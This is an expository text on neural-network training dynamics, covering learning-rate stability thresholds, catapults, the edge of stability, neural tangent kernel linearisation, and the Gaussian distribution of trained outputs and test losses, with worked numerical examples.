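When the learning rate is between $1/\lambda_{\max}$ and $2/\lambda_{\max}$, the error along the steepest direction changes sign at every step but still shrinks. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the $2/\lambda_{\max}$ threshold with a quadratic function whose curvatures are 20 and 1. A learning rate of 0.09 multiplies the error in the steep direction by $-0.8$ per step, and 0.11 multiplies it by $-1.2$, so the run at 0.11 diverges even though its shallow direction converges.

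The same learning rate can be tiny for most directions and close to the threshold for one. For the ReLU network with 1,000 mutually orthogonal inputs of length 1, the largest eigenvalue is 0.16 and the other 999 are 0.00084, so the threshold is 12.5. At $\eta = 12$, the error in 999 directions follows gradient flow almost exactly, falling by 1% per step, while the error averaged over the inputs flips sign at each step.

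### Noise from the order of the examples

In stochastic gradient descent, the gradient of the example drawn at each step differs from the average gradient by a random amount with mean zero. Let $s^2$ be the variance of this difference along some direction in weight space. One step then adds noise of variance $\eta^2s^2$. Training for a time $T$ takes $T/\eta$ steps, and if nothing damps the noise, the variances add up to

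$$\frac{T}{\eta}\cdot\eta^2s^2 = \eta T s^2 .$$

With $s = T = 1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 at $\eta = 0.1$ and 0.03 at $\eta = 0.001$. The noise cancels for the same reason that the fraction of heads stabilizes over many coin tosses. Averaging the gradient over a batch of $B$ independently drawn examples divides the variance by $B$.

Li and colleagues model the noisy process with a differential equation that has a random term of size $\sqrt\eta$. Their approximation applies to averages over runs, so it gives the distribution of the weights, not the path of any single run.

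If training time $T$ grows like $1/\eta$ instead of staying fixed, $\eta T$ does not shrink, and noise can accumulate along directions in which the loss is flat. Along a direction in which the gradient pulls the weights back at rate $\lambda$, the variance instead levels off near $\eta s^2/(2\lambda)$. The noise also dies out by itself if the network comes to fit every example exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero. Some noise remains in other limits. *Stochastic Modified Flows, Mean-Field Limits and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives a noisy limit for small learning rates and infinite width together. In the order-parameter setting, an $\eta^2$ term can survive because the number of steps grows with the input dimension.

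At fixed $T$, the randomness of the starting weights remains, so runs with different starting weights generally end at different functions. Because gradient flow is deterministic, runs with the same starting weights end at the same function whatever the order of the examples.

Ordinary training mixes these sources of variation. In an experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), two runs shared all their random choices, but one had a single weight multiplied by 1.001 early in training. After 128 passes through the data, they disagreed on 5.14% of test predictions, compared with 5.19% for runs with entirely different random seeds. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) finds that this sensitivity fades rapidly as training proceeds. By contrast, in a very wide network under 1/√m scaling and below the stability threshold, the kernel is fixed and no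 training error grows, so a small change to one weight changes the output only slightly.

### When any stable learning rate will do

In the simplest setting, the outputs remain Gaussian without a vanishing learning rate. With a fixed kernel, squared error and full batches, one step changes the output at any input $x$ to

$$f(x) - \frac{\eta}{P}\sum_{i=1}^P \Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

This map is affine, meaning that each new output is a weighted sum of the old outputs plus a constant. Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*, use the fact that such a map turns Gaussian outputs into Gaussian outputs. The learning rate affects the mean and covariance after a given number of steps, but the distribution stays Gaussian.

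Even that influence disappears by the end of training. Take a single training input $x$ with $\Theta(x,x) = \lambda$ and starting error $e_0 = f(x) - y$. After $k$ steps the error is $(1-\eta\lambda)^k e_0$, so the output at another input $x'$ moves in total by

$$-\eta\,\Theta(x',x)\,e_0\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-\eta\lambda)^k = -\frac{\Theta(x',x)}{\lambda}\,e_0 .$$

The learning rate $\eta$ cancels out of the geometric series. With many training inputs, the series has matrices in place of numbers, and $\eta$ still cancels if the kernel matrix is invertible, so the final mean and variance given by the linearised theory do not depend on it. If the matrix is nearly singular, some directions train so slowly that training stops before they converge, and the result then depends on the training time. Elsharkawy and colleagues trained ensembles of 150 networks with only 30 neurons per hidden layer,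 at learning rates of 10 for MNIST and 5 for CIFAR in their normalisation. The average test error and its relative spread were about the same size as the infinite-width predictions.

Finite networks also stay close to their linear approximation at learning rates that are not small. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proves this for $\eta < 2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, with an error of order $1/\sqrt m$ throughout training. At that limit, the training error along the fastest and slowest directions shrinks by the same factor at each step. For two orthogonal inputs to the ReLU network, the condition is $\eta < 2$, while the stability threshold is 3.45. For the 1,000 orthogonal inputs, the two limits differ by less than 1%.

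With mini-batches, each training step is still an affine map, but the map depends on which examples are in the batch. The outputs are Gaussian for any one order of the examples, so over random orders they follow a mixture of Gaussians. A small learning rate removes the dependence on order, which reduces the mixture to one Gaussian. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the correction in each step is not linear in the output. Even gradient flow then makes the outputs non-Gaussian, so reducing $\eta$ does not help.

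### Catapults

A fixed-kernel model diverges above the threshold, but a real network often recovers. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explain why with a two-layer network that has a linear activation function, one training input $x = 1$ and the label 0. Under 1/√m scaling its output $f$ and tangent kernel $\lambda$ follow exact equations:

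$$f_{t+1} = \Big(1-\eta\lambda_t+\frac{\eta^2f_t^2}{m}\Big)f_t, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \frac{\eta f_t^2}{m}\,(\eta\lambda_t-4).$$

When $f$ is of ordinary size, the terms with $1/m$ are negligible and the kernel is constant. If $\eta$ is between $2/\lambda_0$ and $4/\lambda_0$, the output grows until $f^2$ is comparable to $m$. The kernel then shrinks because $\eta\lambda_t - 4$ is negative, and training converges once $\lambda_t$ falls below $2/\eta$. If $\eta$ is above $4/\lambda_0$, the kernel also grows and training diverges.

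With a width of 10,000, $\lambda_0 = 2$, $f_0 = 1$ and $\eta = 1.5$, the output's magnitude roughly doubles at each of the first few steps and reaches 57 at step 7, by which time the loss has risen from 0.5 to 1,600. The kernel is then 1.27, just below $2/\eta = 1.33$. It falls to 0.26 one step later and ends near 0.15. The growth phase is short because its length increases only with the logarithm of the width.

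The map from starting output to later output is no longer affine, so a Gaussian distribution of starting outputs does not stay Gaussian. With a fixed kernel, starting the run from 1.4 instead of 1 would make the output at step 7 40% larger. Under the exact equations, it reduces the magnitude from 57 to 37. The infinite-width theorem remains true for any fixed number of steps, but it describes a Gaussian whose variance quadruples at each step.

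Lewkowycz and colleagues saw the same three regimes in deeper networks trained with squared error. With ReLU activations, the largest usable learning rate was about $12/\lambda_0$ instead of $4/\lambda_0$, and they don't explain the difference. Test accuracy was often best at learning rates above the $2/\lambda_0$ threshold, partly because the runs were compared at equal numbers of steps, which favours large learning rates. At equal training time, the advantage disappeared for one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 but persisted for a larger one.

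The smallest example of a catapult has two weights whose product should equal 1. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a run with $\eta = 0.95$ starts where the loss is steep. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the run settles where the curvature is 2.01, below the stability limit $2/\eta = 2.11$. No minimum of this loss has a curvature below 2, so all of them are unstable for $\eta > 1$. Classification can tolerate larger learning rates. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that for certain starting weights, an arbitrarily large learning rate produces one spike in the loss, followed by an exponentially small loss after the second update.

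With mini-batches, whether a catapult occurs depends on chance. Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study the linear network with several inputs $s_i$, all labelled 0, and one random example per step. While $f$ is small, each step multiplies it by $1-\eta\lambda s_i^2$. If the average of $\log|1-\eta\lambda s_i^2|$ is positive, a large spike is almost certain in a wide network. If the average is negative but some factors exceed 1 in absolute value, the probability of a spike falls only as a power of the width.

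Suppose $\eta\lambda = 2.5$ and there are two equally likely examples with $s^2 = 1$ and $s^2 = 0.2$. Each step then multiplies $|f|$ by 1.5 or 0.5, so the average logarithm of the factor is negative and most runs converge. But the chance that $|f|$ ever grows by a factor $M$ is of order $1/M$. For the spike that a network with a million neurons needs to change its kernel, that chance is about one in a thousand. Full-batch training on the same data multiplies $f$ by $-0.5$ and is stable. Gess and Heydecker also prove that a substantial drop in the kernel without a large spike is exponentially unlikely. Near this threshold, a few runs can therefore leave the linearised regime while the rest stay in it, and a single mean and covariance would describe neither group well.

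### The edge of stability

A learning rate that starts below the threshold may not stay below it. Cohen and colleagues tracked the sharpness during full-batch training. Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction of weight space, and it equals $\lambda_{\max}$ when the network is linear in its weights and the loss is squared error. It tended to rise to $2/\eta$ and then hover there, while the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell over long ones. They named this regime the edge of stability.

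When a standard convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10 by gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate of about 0.0009, roughly 350 times smaller than the limit at the starting sharpness. Gradient flow therefore describes such training poorly at any practical learning rate. The sharpness rose less in wider networks, and under 1/√m scaling the rise vanishes in the infinite-width limit because the kernel stays fixed. A given learning rate is therefore more likely to remain small enough in a wider network.

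*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains why training does not diverge, building on earlier work by Damian and others. When the weights oscillate with amplitude $x$ along the steepest direction, the third-order term in the expansion of the loss adds $\tfrac12x^2\nabla S$ to the gradient, where $S$ is the sharpness. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the oscillation lowers the sharpness. Averaging over the oscillations gives a smooth "central flow", which accurately predicted the long-run path of several practical networks. Two other continuous-time models from 2026, *Rod Flow* and *Edge Flow*, track the oscillations as well.

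Mini-batch noise makes the oscillations larger, so the sharpness settles below $2/\eta$. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) derives that it settles lower by $\eta\beta\sigma^2/(4\alpha)$. Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which training raises the sharpness, $\beta$ is the squared length of the sharpness gradient after removing its component along the direction of greatest curvature, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise along that direction. Smaller batches have a larger $\sigma^2$, so they lead to flatter solutions.

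A mean and a covariance can still be useful at these learning rates. Schmid and Murray (*Stochastic learning flow*, 2026) derive equations for the mean and covariance of the weights across runs. The equations keep the first-order effects of $\eta$ and contain the $2/\eta$ threshold. They trained 256 copies of a small two-layer classifier from the same partly trained weights, and the equations predicted the total variance to within 10% at low and intermediate batch noise. With smaller batches, which are noisier, the distribution developed heavy tails and the predictions failed.

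Large learning rates do not always increase the differences between networks trained from different starting weights either. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) studies two-layer networks under 1/m scaling, trained on one example. The infinite-width equations, with discrete steps, reproduce the kernel's rise to $2/\eta$ and its oscillation there. In networks of width 500, the variance across starting weights kept falling after the kernel reached that threshold.

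## Linearised training and the distribution of trained outputs

Under 1/√m scaling, a wide network starts with Gaussian outputs and a nearly fixed tangent kernel, and a small learning rate makes its training follow gradient flow. The output is a nonlinear function of the weights, but the weights of a wide network move so little during training that a linear approximation around their starting values is accurate. With this approximation, one can solve the training equations exactly.

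### The first-order expansion

Let $\Delta a_j$ and $\Delta w_j$ be the changes in neuron $j$'s weights since the start of training. Dropping every product of two changes leaves

$$f^{\text{lin}}(x) = f_0(x) + \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m \Big[\Delta a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x) + a_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,\Delta w_j\cdot x\Big],$$

where $f_0$ is the untrained output and $a_j$, $w_j$ keep their starting values. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, take this model as their starting point. It is still a nonlinear function of the input $x$. In the weights, however, it is an ordinary linear regression with one random feature per weight, and the features are the derivatives of the output at the start. Since these derivatives never change, the model's tangent kernel stays at its starting value $\Theta_m$.

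### How far the weights move

Write $e_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ for the error on training example $i$. Under gradient flow on the average squared error, the weights of neuron $j$ change at the rates

$$\frac{da_j}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^P e_i\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x_i), \qquad \frac{dw_j}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^P e_i\,a_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x_i)\,x_i .$$

Both rates contain the factor $1/\sqrt m$, and no other factor in them grows with the width. If the errors decay exponentially, their integral over time is finite, so each weight moves by a total of order $1/\sqrt m$ no matter how long training lasts.

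A change of order $1/\sqrt m$ in one neuron's weights, multiplied by the output's scale factor, changes the output by order $1/m$. With random signs, $m$ such contributions would add up to only $1/\sqrt m$. But training moves all the weights in the direction that reduces the same error. For a single training input $x$, let $E = -\int e\,dt$ be the accumulated error. Then $\Delta a_j \approx E\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)/\sqrt m$ and $\Delta w_j \approx E\,a_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,x/\sqrt m$, and the output at $x$ changes by

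$$E\cdot\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\Big[\sigma(w_j\cdot x)^2 + a_j^2\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)^2\,\|x\|^2\Big] = E\,\Theta_m(x,x).$$

Every term in the sum is a square, so the contributions never cancel, and together they move the output by order one.

Take a ReLU network of width 10,000, one training image of 784 pixels scaled to length 1, a starting output of 0 and a target of 1. Since $\Theta_m(x,x)\approx 1$, the accumulated error is about 1. The output weight of an active neuron with $w_j\cdot x = 1$ changes by 0.01, compared with a typical starting size of 1. The vector of all the weight changes has length 1, while the vector of starting weights has length 2,800.

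### The second-order term

The next terms of the expansion, for neuron $j$, are

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\Big[\Delta a_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,\Delta w_j\cdot x + \tfrac12\,a_j\,\sigma''(w_j\cdot x)\,(\Delta w_j\cdot x)^2\Big].$$

Both parts of each neuron's second-order term contain a product of two weight changes. This product is of order $1/m$, and the prefactor reduces it to $m^{-3/2}$. The sum over $m$ neurons is therefore at most of order $1/\sqrt m$, which vanishes as the width grows. The sum is usually smaller, because $\Delta w_j$ is proportional to $a_j$, so both parts change sign when $a_j$ does. With symmetric starting weights, most of the sum cancels and about $1/m$ remains.

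ReLU has a kink at zero, so it has no second derivative there. Training can switch a neuron on or off at $x$ only if its $w_j\cdot x$ starts within about $1/\sqrt m$ of zero. About $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ neurons start that close, and each affects the output by about $1/m$, so their total effect is again at most of order $1/\sqrt m$.

Published bounds often contain an extra logarithm. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) shows where it comes from in a two-layer network with one-dimensional inputs. The second derivatives with respect to the hidden weights form a diagonal matrix, so the largest curvature is the largest entry. That entry contains the largest of $m$ Gaussian output weights, which grows like $\sqrt{\log m}$. The logarithm is therefore due to a few neurons with unusually large output weights, and it disappears if all the output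 weights start at $+1$ or $-1$.

Zhu (2026) points out in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* that the bound also depends on how one measures the size of a weight change. If the measure is the Euclidean length of all the changes together, the second derivative is of order $1/\sqrt m$ and the total movement is of order one, so the error is of order $1/\sqrt m$. If the measure is the largest change in any one neuron, the second derivative is of order $\sqrt m$, and a movement bound of order one would allow an error of order $\sqrt m$. Recovering the smaller error then requires the sharper fact that each neuron moves only by order $1/\sqrt m$, which gives $\sqrt m\cdot(1/\sqrt m)^2 = 1/\sqrt m$.

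This argument is circular. The weights move little because the errors decay quickly, the errors decay quickly because the kernel stays close to its starting value, and the kernel stays close because the weights move little. We can avoid the circularity by fixing a small distance of order $1/\sqrt m$ and supposing that some neuron eventually moves farther than this from its starting point. Until the first time this happens, the kernel stays close to its starting value, so the errors decay exponentially. But then the neuron must have moved less than the fixed distance by that time, which is a contradiction, so no neuron ever moves farther than this distance.

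### The equation for the outputs and its solution

With a fixed kernel, one can drop the weights and follow the outputs directly. Let $F_t$ be the list of the $P$ training outputs at time $t$ and $y$ the list of targets. Write $X$ for the training inputs, $\Theta$ and $K$ for the $P\times P$ matrices of the two kernels on them, and $\Theta(x,X)$ for the row of kernel values between $x$ and each training input. Gradient flow gives

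$$\frac{dF_t}{dt} = -\frac1P\,\Theta\,(F_t-y), \qquad \frac{df_t(x)}{dt} = -\frac1P\,\Theta(x,X)\,(F_t-y).$$

The equation for the training outputs involves only those outputs, and its solution is $F_t = y + e^{-\Theta t/P}(F_0-y)$. Inserting this into the equation for any other input and integrating yields

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) + A_t(x)\,(y-F_0), \qquad A_t(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta t/P}\big).$$

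The row $A_t(x)$ contains $P$ numbers, one for each training input. Each number is the weight of that example's initial error in the change to the output at $x$ by time $t$. In the infinite-width limit these numbers are not random, because $\Theta$ is not.

All the randomness is therefore in the untrained outputs $f_0(x)$ and $F_0$, which are jointly Gaussian with covariances given by $K$. The trained output is a weighted sum of them plus a constant, so it is Gaussian at every training time, as Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, observed. Lee and colleagues wrote out its mean and covariance, which in this notation are

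$$\mu_t(x) = A_t(x)\,y,$$
$$\Sigma_t(x,x') = K(x,x') - A_t(x)\,K(X,x') - K(x,X)\,A_t(x')^\top + A_t(x)\,K\,A_t(x')^\top .$$

The kernel $K$ describes how the outputs vary before training, and $\Theta$ determines how corrections on the training examples spread to other inputs. The targets $y$ appear only in the mean, so replacing all the labels with noise would leave the covariance unchanged. In this limit, how much the trained networks' outputs differ therefore depends on where the training inputs lie and does not show whether their labels are reliable.

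As training time goes to infinity, $A_t(x)$ approaches $\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}$. The mean is then the prediction of kernel regression, which fits the training data exactly and uses $\Theta$ to measure similarity between inputs.

### How the spread disappears on the training inputs

At the training inputs the formulas simplify. The mean is $(I-e^{-\Theta t/P})\,y$ and the covariance is

$$e^{-\Theta t/P}\,K\,e^{-\Theta t/P}.$$

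Let $v_i$ be an eigenvector of $\Theta$ and $\lambda_i$ its eigenvalue divided by $P$. For the combination of outputs $v_i\cdot F_t$, the standard deviation across runs and the error of the mean both fall as $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. Runs therefore agree sooner along directions with larger eigenvalues.

For two ReLU training inputs 60 degrees apart, the eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two outputs (each divided by $\sqrt2$), with rates of 0.736 and 0.264. Before training, the standard deviation across networks is 0.90 for the sum and 0.44 for the difference. By $t=3$ these have fallen to 0.10 and 0.20, so networks now vary more in the difference than in the sum.

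On real data the rates can be much further apart. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest for 512 MNIST digits and a network of width 10,000: 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The spread along the leading direction, which shifts every output by almost the same amount, halves in 15 units of training time. Along the next two directions, halving takes about 640 and 890 units. They see this as an argument for stopping training early, because the slow directions are often the noisier ones. If training stops early, the network also keeps part of its initial randomness in those directions, even on its training examples.

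### One training input and one test input

Consider a ReLU network with one training input $x$ of length 1, whose target is 1, and an orthogonal test input $x'$, also of length 1. The kernel values are $\Theta(x,x)=1$, $\Theta(x',x)=K(x',x)=0.159$ and $K(x,x)=K(x',x')=0.5$. The row $A_t(x')$ then contains the single number $c_t = 0.159\,(1-e^{-t})$. The test output has mean $c_t$ and variance

$$0.5 - 2\,c_t\cdot0.159 + c_t^2\cdot0.5 .$$

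| Training time | Training output: mean | Training output: standard deviation | Test output: mean | Test output: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.707 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.260 | 0.101 | 0.473 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.035 | 0.151 | 0.463 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0.159 | 0.462 |

All trained networks give the same output on the training input, but training removes less than 8% of the variance at the test input. The final standard deviation there is 0.68, more than four times the mean. About 41% of the trained networks give a negative output, and two independently trained networks give outputs of opposite sign 48% of the time. Increasing the width does not remove this variation, because these are the values at infinite width.

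One training example cannot remove much more of the spread than this. The untrained outputs at $x$ and $x'$ have a correlation of 0.32, so $f_0(x)$ explains only a tenth of the variance at $x'$. Training works better at closer inputs. At 60 degrees from the training input, the test mean ends at 0.471 and the variance at 0.324. At 120 degrees, training slightly increases the variance, to 0.504, because the untrained outputs are positively correlated but $\Theta$ is negative, so a correction at $x$ moves the test output in the wrong direction.

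If training changes only the output weights, the output is exactly linear in the trained weights, and $K$ replaces $\Theta$ in $A_t$. The test mean at 90 degrees ends at $0.159/0.5 = 0.318$ and the variance at 0.449, the smallest value that subtracting a multiple of $f_0(x)$ can give. Lee and colleagues show that the final distribution in this case is also a Bayesian posterior, namely the distribution of the untrained networks' outputs restricted to networks that fit the training data. When all the weights train, the final distribution is generally not the posterior of any probabilistic model. Its mean is still the posterior mean for a Gaussian process with covariance $\Theta$, but that process has a posterior variance of 0.975 at $x'$, about twice the actual variance of the trained outputs.

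The difference between 0.318 and 0.159 matters in practice because software libraries usually put the factor $1/\sqrt m$ into the starting weights. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in this set-up, the hidden weights do not train in the infinite-width limit if all the weights share one learning rate. Two networks with the same distribution of outputs before training can therefore have different means and variances afterwards, depending only on where the factor $1/\sqrt m$ is placed.

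### Subtracting the initial output

The spread that remains at test inputs comes entirely from the initial outputs, so one can remove it by training a different function. Keep a copy of the starting weights and fit

$$g(x) = f(x) - f_0(x)$$

to the targets instead of $f$. For a given input, $f_0(x)$ is a constant, so $g$ has the same derivatives and the same tangent kernel as $f$. But $g$ starts at exactly zero everywhere, the initial error is $-y$ in every run, and the solution becomes $g_t(x) = A_t(x)\,y$. In the infinite-width limit this is not random. In the example, every run ends at 0.159 on the test input.

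One has to subtract $f_0$ during training. If one trains $f$ in the ordinary way and subtracts $f_0$ afterwards, the result at the test input is $0.159\,(1-f_0(x))$, which still has a standard deviation of 0.11. At the training input the result is $1-f_0(x)$, so it no longer fits the data.

Zhu makes the network's initial output zero without storing a copy of the initial network. Each hidden neuron appears twice, once with output weight $+1$ and once with $-1$, so the two contributions cancel until training makes the neurons differ. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues use a "shifted network" to start from any chosen function $m(x)$, so a single training run gives the kernel-regression prediction for that starting function.

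At finite width, some spread remains because $\Theta_m$ varies between runs. For the orthogonal test input, a first-order estimate of the standard deviation of $\Theta_m(x',x)/\Theta_m(x,x)$ is $0.45/\sqrt m$, or 0.014 at a width of 1,000. Without the subtraction, the spread is 0.68, almost fifty times as large.

### Theorems for finite networks

Jacot and colleagues proved that the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network stays constant over any fixed training time, provided the activation function has bounded first and second derivatives. Their result does not bound the error at finite width. A year later, Lee and colleagues proved a theorem that covers all training times and gives the rate at which the error shrinks as width grows. It assumes that the network is trained on squared error, either by gradient flow or by full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$.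 The training inputs must be distinct and lie in a bounded region, and the matrix $\Theta$ on those inputs must have a smallest eigenvalue above zero. The activation function's derivative must be bounded and have no jumps or infinitely steep parts, which excludes ReLU.

Under these conditions, for any test input of length at most 1 and with probability as close to one as one likes,

$$\sup_{t\ge0}\,\big|f_t(x)-f^{\text{lin}}_t(x)\big| = O\big(1/\sqrt m\big),$$

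and the tangent kernel also changes by at most this order over the whole of training. It follows that the output of the real network converges to the Gaussian with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$.

The eigenvalue condition usually holds. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, cite a proof that it does whenever the activation function is not a polynomial and the training inputs are in general position. A small eigenvalue is a bigger problem, because the width that the proof of Lee and colleagues requires grows as $1/\lambda_{\min}^4$. ReLU kernel values illustrate this, although the theorem does not cover ReLU. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.84 for two orthogonal training inputs and 0.018 for two inputs 5 degrees apart, so the required width would be about five million times larger in the second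 case, other constants being equal.

Mosig García and colleagues bound the quadratic Wasserstein distance between the trained output at a test input and its Gaussian limit, for a two-layer network of width $m$ with Gaussian starting weights. The squared distance is at most of order $\log m/m$, so the distance is at most of order $\sqrt{\log m/m}$. This bound is much weaker than the rate of $1/m$ known for untrained networks. It holds at any fixed training time and for times that grow as a power of the width, and it requires a bounded activation function, such as tanh.

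In November 2026, Zhu published a version of the convergence argument that the proof assistant Lean has checked in full, including the step that breaks the circularity. For smooth bounded activation functions, frozen biases and paired neurons, the theorem guarantees with high probability that the gradient flow exists, is unique and reduces the training error exponentially. It requires between $2.5\cdot10^{15}$ and $5.4\cdot10^{15}$ neurons for 16 training inputs in 8 dimensions with tanh, and at least $10^{16}$ for 32 inputs in 16 dimensions. These widths are sufficient, but experiments show that far narrower networks already follow the linear theory. The theorem therefore establishes that the argument has no gap but doesn't help in choosing a width.

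### The early experiments

In 2018 Jacot and colleagues trained networks of widths 50 and 1,000 on four points of the unit circle, ten times each from different starting weights. The means and spreads of the outputs looked close to the infinite-width distribution at both widths. But ten runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about 25%, so the test would have missed moderate deviations from that distribution. The kernel grew visibly during 200 training steps at width 500 but hardly changed at width 10,000. Because a larger kernel acts like a larger learning rate, the narrower networks converged faster than the theory predicts.

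In 2019, Lee and colleagues trained a larger ensemble of 100 tanh networks, each with three hidden layers of width 8,192, on 128 examples. They compared the outputs with the formulas at inputs between two training points, and the mean and variance followed the predicted curves throughout training. They also compared single networks with their linearisations. For a ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048, trained on 256 CIFAR images of horses and planes, the outputs, individual weights and loss stayed close to the linear prediction. The root-mean-square error between each network and its linearisation fell as the width increased and rose as the training set grew from 32 to 4,096 examples.

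Predictions were more accurate with the network's own starting kernel $\Theta_m$ than with the infinite-width kernel $\Theta$. The starting kernel differs from $\Theta$ by order $1/\sqrt m$, but in the experiments its drift during training was closer to $1/m$, smaller than the theorem guarantees. The cancellation between positive and negative output weights may be the reason. So for a wide but finite network, most of the error in the infinite-width formulas comes from the random start rather than from nonlinear training.

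### Classification losses

In the same experiments with cross-entropy, the linear approximation was less accurate late in training. Classifiers usually have one output per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the target gives one class a probability of exactly 1, no finite logits can produce that probability. The logits then keep growing, and the weights eventually leave the region in which the linear approximation holds.

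Plenk and colleagues identify two ways to prevent this. One is to add a penalty $\tfrac12\beta\,\|w-w_0\|^2$ on the distance of all the weights $w$ from their starting values $w_0$, which works for any targets. The other is to give every class a positive target probability, as in label smoothing, a common technique that replaces a target of 1 by, say, 0.9. In both cases they prove that the gap between the network and its linearisation is at most of order

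$$\frac{(\log m)^c}{\sqrt m}$$

for all inputs in a bounded region and all training times, with a constant $c$ that depends on the architecture. This is the rate for squared error up to the logarithm. (With label smoothing alone, the theorem fixes the logit of one reference class, because adding the same number to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.) The proof treats the softmax as part of the loss. Earlier work had included it in the network and found that the tangent kernel then changes during training at any width.

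Even in a linearised network, cross-entropy makes the outputs non-Gaussian while training is under way. With label smoothing and no penalty, however, their distribution becomes Gaussian again by the end. Every run reaches the same finite logits $z^*$ on the training inputs, and the final test output is

$$f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}(z^*-F_0),$$

which is the formula for squared error with $z^*$ in place of $y$. In the one-input example with two classes, a single logit and a target probability of 0.9, $z^*$ is $\ln 9 = 2.20$. The test logit ends with a mean of 0.35 and the same variance as before, 0.462.

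With the penalty, the final distribution is only approximately Gaussian. In the same example with a target probability of 1 and $\beta=0.01$, starting logits of $-0.71$, 0 and 0.71 at the training input end at 3.20, 3.36 and 3.54. The gaps between them were equal at the start but are 0.16 and 0.18 at the end, so the distribution is slightly skewed. Plenk and colleagues sample from this distribution without training the networks, by drawing Gaussian starting outputs and solving for the end point of each. They also derive a Gaussian approximation.

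They tested both remedies on a four-layer network that separates odd from even MNIST digits. With no penalty and targets of exactly 0 and 1, the tangent kernel grew without converging. Label smoothing made it converge, though to values clearly different from its initial ones. A penalty with $\beta=0.01$ kept the kernel almost constant, even at relatively small widths.

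## Squared error and the averaging of several networks

The usual measure of a trained network is its loss on inputs outside the training set. With squared error, this loss is quadratic in the outputs, so its average over runs depends only on the outputs' means and variances. Its variance between runs also depends on the outputs' third and fourth moments, which the means and covariances determine when the outputs are Gaussian.

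### The mean and variance of the test loss

For $Q$ test inputs $x_i$ with targets $y_i$, the test loss of one network is

$$L = \frac{1}{2Q}\sum_{i=1}^Q \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 .$$

Let $\mu_i$ be the mean of the trained output at $x_i$ over runs and $\Sigma_{ij}$ the covariance of the outputs at $x_i$ and $x_j$. The bias $\Delta_i = \mu_i - y_i$ is the error of the mean output. Each run's error is then $g_i + \Delta_i$, where $g_i$ is that run's deviation from the mean. Its square is $g_i^2 + 2\Delta_i g_i + \Delta_i^2$, and the middle term averages to zero, so

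$$\mathbb E[L] = \frac{1}{2Q}\sum_{i=1}^Q\big(\Delta_i^2+\Sigma_{ii}\big).$$

This holds for outputs of any distribution with finite variance, and it does not involve the covariances between different inputs.

The variance of the loss is harder to obtain because it depends on how the squared errors at two inputs vary together:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big((g_i+\Delta_i)^2,(g_j+\Delta_j)^2\big) = \mathrm{Cov}(g_i^2,g_j^2) + 2\Delta_j\,\mathbb E[g_i^2g_j] + 2\Delta_i\,\mathbb E[g_ig_j^2] + 4\Delta_i\Delta_j\Sigma_{ij}.$$

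For a general distribution, the third and fourth moments in this formula are new information. For a Gaussian, they follow from Wick's theorem, which statisticians call Isserlis' theorem. The third moments vanish, and the rule for four-fold averages gives $\mathbb E[g_i^2g_j^2] = \Sigma_{ii}\Sigma_{jj} + 2\Sigma_{ij}^2$. Subtracting $\mathbb E[g_i^2]\,\mathbb E[g_j^2] = \Sigma_{ii}\Sigma_{jj}$ leaves $2\Sigma_{ij}^2$, and therefore

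$$\mathrm{Var}(L) = \frac{1}{2Q^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^Q\big(\Sigma_{ij}^2+2\,\Delta_i\Delta_j\,\Sigma_{ij}\big).$$

Elsharkawy and colleagues derive both formulas for trained networks in this way.

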